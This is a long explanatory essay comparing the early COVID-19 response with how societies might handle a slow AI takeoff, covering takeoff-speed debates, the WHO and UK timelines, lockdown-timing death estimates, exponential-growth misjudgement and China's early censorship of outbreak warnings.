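# What the COVID-19 response shows about whether societies can coordinate against slow-building technological risks

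## Why is the early pandemic used as evidence about technological risk?

The coronavirus that causes COVID-19 appeared in the Chinese city of Wuhan in late 2019 and spread to nearly every country within months. Governments responded by closing schools, shops and borders on a scale unprecedented in peacetime. People who study catastrophic risks, the kind that could kill a large part of humanity, began to draw lessons from the pandemic almost immediately. Many of them had worried for years about advanced artificial intelligence, and they wanted to know what early 2020 showed about how governments and ordinary people would behave as that danger came closer.

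AI is the main example in this literature of a slow-building technological risk, meaning a danger from a technology that grows over months or years. People have time to notice such a risk and respond, but there is no obvious way to find out beforehand whether they will. The essay *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, from June 2020, grew out of a comment its author posted on 27 February, when the forecasting site Metaculus gave the virus a 19% chance of spreading to billions of people. The comment described the moment as partly a test run for an existential risk (the "X-risk" of the title), which is one that could end humanity or permanently wreck its future. Its author expected that people would again face about a one-in-five chance of a major disaster within the year at some point in the coming decades, perhaps a few months before a nuclear war or a dangerously fast advance in AI.

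### Slow and fast takeoff

How much time a society would get depends on the speed of what AI researchers call takeoff. AI Impacts, a research group, describes takeoff as AI's shift from having little influence in the world to having overwhelming influence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Much of the later debate uses a different measure. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

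World output now grows just under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. In a slow takeoff, the world therefore spends some years growing at around 19% before growth reaches 100%, and AI transforms the economy before it far exceeds human ability. Bostrom would have called much of this "moderate". In a fast takeoff, AI skips that middle stage and goes from modest to overwhelming ability in days, weeks or months.

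In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) explains how the fast and slow views of AI takeoff differ. On the fast view, once AI can do all of AI research, it keeps improving AI software, and vastly superhuman systems arrive within months. On the slow view, this feedback loop also needs robots, chip factories and the rest of the physical supply chain before it can run at full speed, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect neither kind of takeoff.

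Christiano expects a slow takeoff because anyone who can build an impressive machine could have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and that one would already have changed a great deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a fast takeoff, answers that progress can be smooth on some graph and still take everyone by surprise. The blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, even though the rate of improvement is the same. This matters for the comparison with COVID because a slow takeoff gives a useful warning only if people can see it happening.

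If societies can coordinate against slow-building risks, a slow AI takeoff should have several advantages. Krakovna (2020), in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, lists three: institutions can learn from experience with weaker systems, act on warning signs, and agree in time that the problem is serious. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* describes how this might work (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities). Developers could use each generation of models to help make the next one safe. Legislators, who tend to react to things that have already happened, would have something to react to and time to draft a law. Ordinary people would get used to the systems and learn to guard against their bad effects. The same post quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying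 that many people at the company think a slow takeoff is safer because it leaves more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

The drawback of a slow takeoff is that it involves many companies and several governments, all competing as usual with no one in charge, whereas the outcome of a fast takeoff depends mostly on the first team to develop advanced AI and what that team prepared. Krakovna therefore doubts that a slow takeoff would be much safer unless institutions improve. Optimism about a slow takeoff assumes that societies can coordinate on a large scale, which the pandemic recently required the whole world to do.

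How long societies have to respond is still in dispute. In September, Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that AI pioneers and executives were warning of an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in ability once AI improves AI. In a November podcast interview, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while fellow researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave over 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). If the shorter estimates are right, the time available is closer to the months governments had in 2020 than the word "slow" suggests.

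### From the first case to the lockdowns

*Timeline* (Xu, 2020) dates the first known case to 8 December 2019. Wuhan's health commission received a report of three cases in one family on 26 December and told the national authorities about a pneumonia of unknown cause on 30 December. The World Health Organization (WHO) found the commission's public statement the next day. *Listings of WHO's response to COVID-19* (WHO, 2020) gives a day-by-day account of what followed.

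For most of January it was unclear whether the virus passed from person to person. Chinese authorities had identified a new coronavirus by 9 January, and WHO had its genetic sequence by the 11th. Thailand reported the first confirmed case outside China on the 13th. On 14 January WHO said at a press briefing that limited human-to-human transmission was "certainly possible", but on Twitter it relayed the Chinese investigators' finding of "no clear evidence" for it. On 20 January Zhong Nanshan, a leading Chinese respiratory doctor, confirmed on state television that people were infecting one another. WHO's regional office called this "very clear" a day later.

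On 23 January the Chinese government sealed off Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people. The same day, WHO's emergency committee split evenly on whether to recommend declaring an international emergency. The rules had no intermediate level of warning, and several members thought they knew too little to say yes. On 30 January the committee agreed, and WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, which WHO's *Rolling updates on coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2020) describes as the highest level of alarm under international law. By then 18 countries outside China had 98 cases between them and no deaths.

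Little happened in most countries outside China in February 2020. On 4 February, when there were 176 known cases outside China, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told governments that they had a "window of opportunity". On 24 February, a joint team of Chinese and international experts who had made field visits to Wuhan and other places warned that much of the world was not ready "in mindset and materially" to do what China had done.

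The lockdowns then came within about two weeks of one another. Italy announced a national one on 9 March. On 11 March WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic and complained of "alarming levels of inaction". That description had no legal force, unlike WHO's emergency declaration in January. Spain followed on 14 March, France on the 17th and the United Kingdom on the 23rd. The United States never had a national stay-at-home order. California issued the first statewide one on 19 March, New York's took effect on the 22nd, and most other states had joined them by early April. Much of the later argument is about the weeks between WHO's emergency declaration and the lockdowns, a gap of 39 days for Italy and 53 for the United Kingdom.

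By mid-April WHO was publishing guidance on how to lift restrictions, and by June most European governments had begun to lift them, although the virus was still spreading. Mendhe (2020), in *Timeline*, reported on 10 June that the worldwide count had passed seven million cases and 400,000 deaths, and that WHO had just announced the highest daily number of new cases so far.

### What a lockdown does

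Epidemiologists summarise the spread of a disease with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1, and small differences in R compound quickly. If R is 3, one case leads to 3 new ones, then 9, then 27, and 59,049 in the tenth round of infection. If R is 0.7, a thousand cases lead to 700 new ones, then 490, and about 28 in the tenth round.

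R is roughly the product of three things: how many people an infected person meets in a day, how likely each meeting is to pass on the virus, and how many days the person stays infectious. In early 2020 doctors had no vaccine and no proven drug, and governments could most easily change the number of meetings. Lockdown and distancing measures are rules that slow infection by limiting contact, such as stay-at-home orders, school closures and bans on gatherings. Researchers call them non-pharmaceutical interventions. People can also cut their contacts voluntarily, and in many places they started before governments ordered them to.

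*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* puts R at 3 to 4 when the virus spread unchecked. To push it below 1 by reducing contact alone, a population has to cut more than two thirds of its risky meetings if R starts at 3, and more than three quarters if it starts at 4. Those are large cuts, but by the essay's figures, European lockdowns brought R down to between 0.6 and 0.8, and Wuhan's brought it to 0.4.

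Delay mattered because infections multiplied quickly. WHO marked 100,000 confirmed cases worldwide on 7 March 2020 and more than a million on 4 April, a doubling about every eight days. Some of that increase came from wider testing, but at such a rate, a government that waited eight days started its lockdown with about twice as many infections.

### Coordination at three levels

In this debate, coordination means that many people, firms or states each act, or hold back, in ways that avoid a shared harm. The pandemic required it at three levels, and writers who draw lessons from COVID do not always say which level they mean.

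One level of coordination is people following rules. A stay-at-home order works only if millions of households each decide to put up with it. Another is a government acting in time. Ministers have to spend money and close businesses while case numbers still look trivial, accepting an obvious cost for a benefit that is only forecast. The remaining level is states acting together by sharing what they know, supplying one another and keeping to common rules. States repeatedly promised to cooperate. At an emergency summit on 26 March 2020, the leaders of the G20, the group of the largest economies, pledged to "do whatever it takes", and in May more than 130 countries sponsored a resolution on joint action at WHO's annual assembly.

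Coordination can succeed at one of these levels and fail at another. A public may obey a government that acted far too late, and a country may suppress its own epidemic while buying up masks that its neighbour needs. The lessons for AI therefore depend on the level. Compliance with a lockdown is evidence about how citizens behave, but it is little evidence about whether rival governments or companies would hold back together.

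### Why this case, and how people read it

Some writers use nuclear near-misses or climate change as evidence about technological risk, but the early pandemic has several advantages. Almost every government faced the same virus within the same few months and chose its own response, so researchers can compare the results. The pandemic was also recent, and many of the institutions that handled it would also have to handle AI. It was unusually well measured, and in 2020 anyone with a phone could follow the daily count of cases. By comparison, nobody knows exactly where or when the 1918 influenza began. People also wrote down what they expected to happen, with dates and often with probabilities, so researchers can check who was wrong and in which direction.

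Experts had also warned for years that a dangerous coronavirus might emerge, and two earlier ones, SARS from 2002 and MERS from 2012, had each killed hundreds of people. Governments in 2020 could hardly claim that nobody had told them such a pandemic was possible, even if they had not expected this virus at that time. This is the part of the comparison that appeals to people interested in AI, because experts have been warning about AI for years too.

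Three readings of the same few months have come out of this.

One view is that most governments ignored the warnings they had. Krakovna, who holds this view, argues that the pandemic offered the advantages people hope for from a slow AI takeoff, and that most of the world's institutions wasted them.

On the second reading, the reaction was late but strong. Governments and the public did little while the danger was distant, then did far more than most forecasters had thought possible once it was close. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* concludes that a society that plans badly may still respond forcefully at the last moment if it gets some warning.

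On the third reading, the strong reaction was itself the failure. Its supporters hold that governments acted out of fear, copied one another's lockdowns, and did more harm through lost schooling, work and freedom than the measures prevented. People who hold this view will worry less about the public ignoring the next danger than about a frightened government overreacting to it.

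## Did governments act on the warnings they had?

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, thinks that most governments did not act on the warnings they had. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, she asks whether governments responding to the virus used the three advantages that a slow takeoff is supposed to bring.

She first considers learning from experience, and compares SARS, an earlier and smaller outbreak of a similar virus, to a weaker AI system. Governments learned some useful things from SARS, but the lessons did not apply well to COVID-19 because the new virus behaved differently. Most importantly, people without symptoms could spread it. General AI may likewise differ from earlier AI in ways that make safety methods that used to work stop working.

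Experts had long warned of a pandemic, and Western governments had at least a month to prepare while the epidemic spread in China. Most neither bought protective equipment nor built up testing, though both would have been cheap. Krakovna finds this discouraging because a pandemic is a danger that everyone recognises and can easily picture. Governments that neglect cheap precautions against a pandemic seem unlikely to do better with AI, where the danger is less tangible and less well understood.

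The last advantage is timely agreement that the problem is serious. In March 2020 people were still calling the virus "overblown" and "just like the flu", so anyone who wanted to act in time had to act before most people agreed. Krakovna expects the same with AI. Each time a system does something new, sceptics can decide it was never a test of real AI, and they can keep doing this until general AI arrives.

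This is why she has doubts about a slow takeoff. The upheaval it causes might lead people to replace bad institutions with better ones, but the old institutions could also fail before anyone has built new ones.

Whether AI is enough like a pandemic for this conclusion to follow is a separate dispute. Readers can check her account of what governments did against the official inquiries, which had far more evidence than she had in 2020.

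### Plans and stockpiles before 2020

The broadest of these inquiries came from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's director-general set up at the request of member states. Its leaders were Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. In *COVID-19* (2021), the panel counted at least 11 high-level panels and commissions that had recommended better preparation since the 2009 flu pandemic. They had written 16 reports, and governments had never carried out most of the recommendations.

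Cost is a poor excuse for failing to prepare. In 2016 one of those commissions proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparation and estimated that pandemics could cost more than $6 trillion over the 21st century. A hundred years of the extra spending would total $450 billion, less than a tenth of that. The Independent Panel expected COVID alone to cost the world $10 trillion in lost output by the end of 2021.

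Governments had built up stockpiles of medical supplies after the 2009 pandemic and then let them run down. In early February 2020 WHO was already warning of delays of four to six months for masks and protective suits, and by March the gap between what the world needed and what factories could make was about 40%. This complicates Krakovna's complaint a little, because a government that started buying in February already faced a long wait, and supplies would have been cheaper years earlier.

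On SARS, the record is in one way worse than she suggests. People with SARS did not infect others until several days after they fell ill, so doctors could contain it by screening and isolating patients. Experts understood at the time that this was luck and that a fast-moving virus that spread without symptoms would be much deadlier. Governments had therefore heard about the very difference that caught them out. (Krakovna also says that COVID was more virulent than earlier epidemics, which is wrong for SARS. SARS killed 774 of its 8,096 known patients, nearly one in ten, while by April 2021 COVID had killed about one in fifty of its confirmed cases.)

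But some institutions did learn from earlier outbreaks. The East Asian governments that SARS had hit hardest set up clear chains of command and used them in 2020, and countries that had fought Ebola also drew on that experience. Preparation was strongest in vaccine research. After the West African Ebola epidemic, the new Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations began paying for early work on vaccines against likely epidemics. By 20 January 2020, when there were fewer than 600 known COVID cases worldwide, it was backing candidates from Moderna and Oxford University.

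These exceptions don't contradict Krakovna's claim, which was about "most" institutions. They show that governments can learn from a smaller disaster, although those that did had usually suffered it themselves.

### February 2020

When WHO's emergency committee recommended declaring an international emergency on 30 January 2020, it said that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated them, traced their contacts and promoted distancing. Only a minority of countries put together a full response at that point, a few before they had a confirmed case. Many others waited through February, which the Independent Panel called "a lost month", and acted in March, when the virus was spreading widely at home or their hospitals were starting to fill.

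Four years later, Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, used the same phrase. Her statement on the inquiry's *Module 2 report, core decision making and political governance*, published in November 2025, calls the response of the country's four governments (in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast) "too little, too late". Chinese officials had suppressed some early information, but British scientists realised that the virus was causing far more serious illness in China than the official figures showed, and that it had already spread beyond the country. All four governments knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch it. It also became clear that the system for testing people and tracing their contacts was too small.

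The British government did not speed up its response. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not chair a meeting of Cobra, the government's emergency committee, until 2 March. He spent the February school holiday at a country retreat, and the inquiry's report, as quoted in the Morning Star, found no sign that anyone briefed him "to any significant extent" about the virus that week. False confidence was part of the problem. The health department had told the rest of the government that it could cope, and *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports that the department's top civil servant failed to correct that impression. The inquiry's earlier report found that the country was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency.

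Inquiries have the advantage of hindsight, as the Independent Panel admits, and the warnings in early 2020 were less clear than they look now. WHO described the evidence as it stood and did not tell countries to assume the worst, and its emergency committee advised against travel restrictions. The panel thinks WHO should have told governments from the start to assume that the virus was passing between people. The unclear warnings excuse some confusion in January, but by February Chinese experts had confirmed on television that it was, and Wuhan was under lockdown.

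Hallett is no enthusiast for lockdowns, and her criticism would hold even for someone who thinks they were a mistake. On 16 March the UK government advised people to isolate if they had symptoms and to keep their distance from others. If it had given this advice earlier, when there were fewer cases, the compulsory lockdown of 23 March might have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary. She thinks the governments had no choice by 23 March, but only because they had not acted sooner. They also had no plan for a lockdown or for ending one.

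### What a week of delay costs

If cases double every three days, a government that waits one week to act faces about five times as many cases (2^(7/3) ≈ 5), and one that waits two weeks faces about 25 times as many.

A doubling time of three days is realistic for Britain in March 2020. *COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0* (Dropkin, 2020) estimated the epidemic's early growth rate from records of deaths in England and Wales, and that rate implies a doubling about every 2.7 days. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) found that confirmed cases in England rose by a factor of about 1.21 a day, which doubles them every 3.6 days. Worldwide, confirmed cases took about eight days to double that month, but that total included China, where the epidemic was already under control.

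| Doubling time | Growth in one week | Growth in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 days (Dropkin, deaths) | 5.9 times | 35 times |
| 3 days | 5 times | 25 times |
| 3.6 days (Arnold and colleagues, cases) | 3.8 times | 14 times |
| 8 days (worldwide confirmed cases) | 1.8 times | 3.4 times |

Cases also fall much more slowly than they rise, so even people who disliked lockdown had a strong reason to want it sooner. Arnold and colleagues found that under lockdown each day's new cases were about 0.96 times the previous day's, so they took 17 days to halve. At their rates, an extra week of unchecked growth multiplies cases by 3.8, which takes about 33 days of lockdown to reverse. England spent 69 days in full lockdown up to 1 June. In their full simulation, it would have reached the same low level of new cases after 35 days if it had locked down a week earlier.

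### Estimating the avoidable deaths

The best-known finding of the British inquiry is that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. A figure like this has to come from a model, which researchers fit to what actually happened and then run again with a different lockdown date.

Arnold and colleagues used a simple model that split the spring into three periods: fast growth, slower growth after the government advised distancing, and decline after the lockdown. They moved the two turning points a week earlier and simulated the result 100,000 times. In the simulations, confirmed cases by 1 June fell by 74%. They multiplied the remaining cases by the share of cases that had ended in death, and got about 34,000 fewer deaths, 21,000 of them in hospitals. They trust the figure for cases more than the one for deaths, partly because many people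 died in care homes, where a general lockdown did less to stop the virus.

The inquiry's figure matches the estimate from a much more detailed Imperial College London model, described in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). The model divides the population by age and stage of infection, treats care homes and hospital wards separately, and is fitted to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys in each of England's seven health regions. In the model, locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths up to 1 July from 48,600 to 25,600, while locking down a week later would have raised them to 132,800.

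The model gives a 95% probability that the lower figure lies between 15,900 and 38,400, so the earlier lockdown could have saved about 10,000 to 33,000 lives. Hallett's statement gave the central figure without the range. An earlier lockdown would have left more people without immunity, and Knock and colleagues warn that the second wave could then have been larger unless the government had also brought its autumn measures forward.

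The range covers only the uncertainty inside the model, and the model itself may be wrong. Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, rebuilt the model to test how much its results depended on its assumptions. In the original, the trend in risky contact could change direction only on 12 dates, which the modellers had picked to match government announcements and measures. Wood and Wit let the trend follow the data more freely and corrected two of the time delays. In the rebuilt model, R probably fell below 1 some days before the lockdown began. They concluded that there was "no sound basis" for using the model to estimate how many people would have died with a different lockdown date. *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* works backwards from daily deaths to the time of infection. It also finds that infections were falling before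 the lockdown, and argues that they would have kept falling without it.

After the inquiry reported, the Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson similarly accused it of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*.

These critics have a good case against the precise number and against giving the lockdown all the credit, but the case against delay still holds. Government advice, school closures, the lockdown or fear turned the epidemic round in the second half of March, and far fewer people would have caught the virus if that had happened a week earlier. But if people stayed at home because they saw others dying, no government could simply have brought that change forward by a week.

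### The later waves

By the autumn of 2020 the British governments had better data and more tests than in the first wave, and scientists had been predicting a second wave for months. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the governments still repeated many of their mistakes, and called this "inexcusable". It judged that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have worked, and that England's milder rules were never likely to work. Scotland, which quickly introduced strict local measures, avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

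The Alpha variant, which spread more easily, then emerged in Kent. The four governments kept their plans to relax the rules for Christmas as cases climbed, and changed them only when infections reached a critical level. In a later comment on her own essay, Krakovna wrote that the government did not want to "cancel Christmas" even though everyone knew by then that a prompt lockdown works better.

She was more hopeful about the response to Omicron, the variant that arrived in late 2021. Britain and Canada imposed pointless travel bans when the variant was already spreading inside their borders, but she thought governments on the whole moved faster than they had against the original virus. Perhaps institutions get better at heeding warnings with practice, at least when the new warning resembles the last one. If so, accidents with limited AI systems might train governments to respond to more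 dangerous ones.

The inquiry's findings only partly support her. It says that the British governments had learned enough to plan their exit from the 2021 lockdown properly. But although their advisers had repeatedly named a variant that could escape immunity as the biggest strategic risk, the governments still had no detailed plan for one when Omicron appeared. The inquiry says the consequences would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants. Reacting faster once a variant has arrived is an improvement, but a slow-building risk should give people time to prepare before it arrives.

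### Misjudging growth

One reason people waited is that exponential growth is hard to imagine. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to picture it as a straight line, and in March 2020 several of them tested whether people were picturing the spread of the virus this way.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans. In one, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses formed nearly a straight line. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

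The researchers then tried to correct it. In another experiment, they told all participants the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then asked them to forecast the number 15 days ahead. Half the participants gave only a final number, while the other half worked up to it in three-day steps. The final forecasts of those who worked in steps were 173% higher, and they supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly.

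Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, about an imaginary country with 974 cases. The students estimated how many cases there would be after 30 days if the number grew by 26% a day. The correct answer is about a million, but the median guess was 15,000. When Schonger and Sele described the same growth as a doubling every three days, the median guess rose to 256,000, still about a quarter of the correct answer.

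The students did even worse when asked what distancing would achieve. Slowing growth from 26% to 9% a day would prevent about 985,000 cases in the 30 days, but the median guess was 8,600. When the researchers instead gave doubling times and asked how many days the measures would gain before the country reached a million cases, the median answer was correct, at 50. The public will probably understand a health minister who talks about gaining seven weeks better than one who talks about growth rates.

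These findings come from students and paid online volunteers, and may not apply to cabinet ministers, who had professional modellers to do the calculations. However, *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that even people with advanced training in mathematics make the mistake. Still, the British governments had the 80% worst case in writing in early 2020 and did not act on it, so bad arithmetic can explain only part of the delay.

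### The fear of overreacting

Early action looks excessive because it has to come while the numbers are small. England recorded its first COVID death on 5 March. To lock down a week earlier, the government would have had to confine the whole country to its homes 11 days after that death. If the Imperial model is right, about 25,600 people would then have died in the first wave instead of 48,600. Nobody would have seen the 23,000 deaths the earlier lockdown prevented, and many people would have asked whether it had been necessary.

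The downsides of acting, by contrast, are certain and immediate. The Independent Panel thinks this is much of the reason governments lost February. They did not know how bad the disease would be, and "wait and see" seemed to have fewer downsides. Arnold and colleagues point out that for most problems it does, because most do not grow fivefold in a week. Krakovna adds that concern for reputation also discourages early action. People who dismiss a distant danger seem like careful sceptics, while those who want to act early seem to be panicking, even though the sceptics were taking the larger risk in 2020.

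Some leaders also played down the danger on purpose. President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in a recorded interview on 7 February 2020 that the virus was deadlier than even a severe flu, and in another on 19 March that he had wanted to play it down to avoid creating a panic. Before Woodward released the recordings, Lammers and colleagues had described Trump as someone who misjudged the virus's growth and fixated on a low early count. The recordings suggest that he understood more than he said in public, though avoiding panic is also a convenient explanation for a politician to give afterwards.

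Worrying about panic is reasonable, because frightened people may buy up the masks that nurses need or crowd into hospitals when they are not ill. But most people cannot assess a new disease themselves, so they judge the danger partly by how worried the authorities seem. If a government stays calm in public for too long, it then has to tell people to stay at home because of a disease it had told them not to worry about a few weeks earlier.

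## What did official censorship do to the warnings?

In the first weeks of the outbreak, the Chinese authorities played down the danger and stopped doctors, laboratories and journalists from raising the alarm. Writers on technological risk often cite Wuhan as the case where the state suppressed an existing warning. That is broadly right, but it is much harder to say who was responsible or how much difference the censorship made.

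### From the first test results to 20 January

Doctors in Wuhan quickly realised something was wrong, and in December they sent samples from patients with unexplained pneumonia to commercial genetics companies. By 27 December one company, Vision Medicals, had worked out most of the genome of a new coronavirus that resembled SARS, according to *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caixin. The company telephoned the hospital instead of sending its results as usual. Another laboratory tested a different patient and mistakenly reported SARS itself.

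The mistaken result was the one that alerted the public. On the evening of 30 December, several Wuhan doctors, including the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang, shared it privately so that friends and colleagues could protect themselves, and the messages spread online. The city's health commission had sent hospitals "urgent notices" about the pneumonia that day, and these leaked too. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* records that by 31 December someone had posted a machine translation of a Chinese news report to ProMED, an international service for outbreak news. WHO's head of emergencies, Michael Ryan, has said his agency first learned of the cases from a platform that scans open sources.

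On 2 January national television reported that the authorities had punished eight people for spreading rumours. China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020) describes how Li signed a police letter the next day acknowledging that his message had been "illegal". He went back to work, caught the virus and died on 7 February. His message had wrongly identified the disease as SARS, but he was right that it was dangerous. Early warnings are often partly wrong, so a ban on unverified claims will block many useful ones.

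On 3 January the National Health Commission, China's top health authority, told laboratories to hand their virus samples to approved institutions or destroy them, and to publish nothing without permission. By 5 January three state laboratories and Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, had the full genome. Zhang told the commission that the virus probably spread through the respiratory tract and recommended precautions in public places. China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) raised its emergency level on 6 January but did not tell the public or many of its own staff.

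Nobody published the genome until 11 January, when Zhang's team posted it on a website for virologists. Health officials temporarily closed his laboratory the next day, and the state laboratories rushed to publish their own sequences. Kang (2021), in *China Confronts COVID-19*, a collection of Associated Press investigations, shows that the delay held up scientists in Thailand. By 9 January they had found a coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan and had part of its genome, but they could not show that it was the Wuhan virus without a published sequence to compare it with. Zhang's sequence was a perfect match when he released it.

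WHO was also short of information. In public it praised China's openness, but in recordings of internal meetings its staff complained that they were getting news only 15 minutes before it appeared on Chinese state television. WHO could not force a government to hand over data, and its officials worried about losing the access they had.

According to internal bulletins, the national CDC registered no new cases for almost two weeks from 5 January, while hundreds of patients were turning up in hospitals. To confirm a case, doctors had to send a sample to Beijing for sequencing. Experts visiting from Beijing looked for severe pneumonia in people who had been to one seafood market, so they missed milder cases and people infected elsewhere. A CDC employee told the Associated Press that the lack of new cases had helped persuade some researchers there that the virus did not spread easily between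 people.

Thailand's announcement of a case on 13 January prompted Chinese officials to act. The next day the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference to prepare for a pandemic. The commission sent out 63 pages of instructions marked not for public disclosure. On 15 January a senior Chinese CDC official was given a leading role in the emergency planning, then said on state television that the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission was low. More than 3,000 people caught the virus in the six days before President Xi Jinping and Zhong Nanshan, a respiratory doctor, spoke publicly on 20 January.

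### How solid is this account?

Much of this account rests on documents. *Beijing ordered destruction of early coronavirus samples, secret memo shows*, from the campaigning organisation U.S. Right to Know, gives the full order of 3 January, which the group obtained by suing the US State Department. Li's letter is public, and the Associated Press confirmed the contents of the teleconference memo with two other sources.

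The evidence for other parts of this account is weaker. Caixin also reports that a Hubei provincial official telephoned a genetics company on 1 January and told it to stop testing and destroy its samples, but this comes from one anonymous employee. The reasons for the orders are mostly inferred. The commission cited biosafety, and Chinese law does restrict work on dangerous new viruses. Some scientists blamed professional rivalry, saying CDC researchers wanted to publish first. The six days of silence may reflect the memo's emphasis on social stability ahead of the big political meetings in March. A political scientist told the Associated Press that leaders were waiting to see what happened, but he called this his guess.

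A routine database check, as well as secrecy, held up the genome. On 28 December Lili Ren, a virologist at a state institute in Beijing, submitted a nearly complete sequence to GenBank, a database run by the US government. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Investigation Reveals China's Lack of COVID-19 Transparency* presents this as proof of Chinese concealment, but also complains that the United States had the sequence and "apparently had no idea". The US National Institutes of Health told the committee that the submission lacked information needed for publication, VOA reported. The check for missing information had therefore kept the genome unpublished on an American server for two weeks.

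### What the censors blocked

The best measurements of online censorship come from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Its *Censored Contagion* (2020) studied two Chinese apps that work differently. YY, a live-streaming service, kept its list of banned words inside the app, so the researchers could decode it and check it every hour. On 31 December 2019, YY added 45 terms about the outbreak, including "unknown Wuhan pneumonia" and "Wuhan seafood market".

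WeChat, China's main messaging app, filters messages on its own servers, so the researchers had to find its rules by experiment. They set up a group chat between one account registered to a Chinese phone number and two registered to Canadian numbers, then sent the text of news articles from one of the Canadian accounts. If the Chinese account did not receive an article, they cut the text down to the smallest combination of words that triggered the block. Between 1 January and 15 February they found 516 blocked combinations about the virus. Many criticised the government, but others were neutral, such as the name of the US health agency with the word "coronavirus".

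Of those 516 combinations, 384 turned up in February, after Xi had told the country about the danger. Part of the rise may reflect the greater amount of news to test. Even so, the WeChat results are better evidence of how the state protected its reputation during the crisis than of how it hid the outbreak in early January. They show which words the company would have blocked but don't measure how many real messages it stopped.

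Citizen Lab's follow-up, *Censored Contagion II* (2020), says it is unclear how far the government directed each decision. Chinese law makes companies responsible for what users post, so a cautious company may block more than it has been told to. The evidence of direct orders to news websites is stronger. ProPublica's *Leaked Documents Show How China's Army of Paid Internet Trolls Helped Censor*, a joint investigation with *The New York Times*, describes a directive from the first week of January. In it, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, told news sites to use only government material and not to compare the disease with SARS.

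Most people probably never ran into a blocked message, because they did not know there was anything to discuss. *Limited Early Warnings and Public Attention to Coronavirus Disease 2019 in China* reports that a random sample of users of Weibo, a Twitter-like site, paid little attention to the outbreak in early January. The researchers found only eight posts that censors had removed after publication, but their method could not detect posts Weibo had filtered out beforehand.

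People did look for outside news once they were frightened. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) tracked the use of websites that China blocks. After the Wuhan lockdown, the number of people posting on Twitter in Chinese from inside China rose by up to 40%, and it stayed about 10% higher in the long run. The researchers' rough estimate is 320,000 new users. Daily views of Chinese-language Wikipedia rose from 12.8 million in December to 14.7 million by the spring, and some of the extra readers went on to look up political events that the state had censored for decades. But people have to suspect that something is wrong before they go to the trouble of getting round a censor, and this surge came after the government had sounded the alarm. The 320,000 new users were also few beside WeChat's billion.

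### What did the silence cost?

Estimates of the harm usually rely on *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues, 2020), which modelled the epidemic in 340 Chinese cities and used smartphone data to estimate how people moved within and between them. In the model, starting China's control measures one week earlier cut the number of cases by the end of February by 66%, two weeks earlier by 86% and three weeks earlier by 95%. The paper estimated that there were actually about 114,000 cases, so earlier action would have left roughly 39,000, 16,000 and 6,000 respectively. *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* used another model and found somewhat smaller reductions of 57% for one week and 93% for three.

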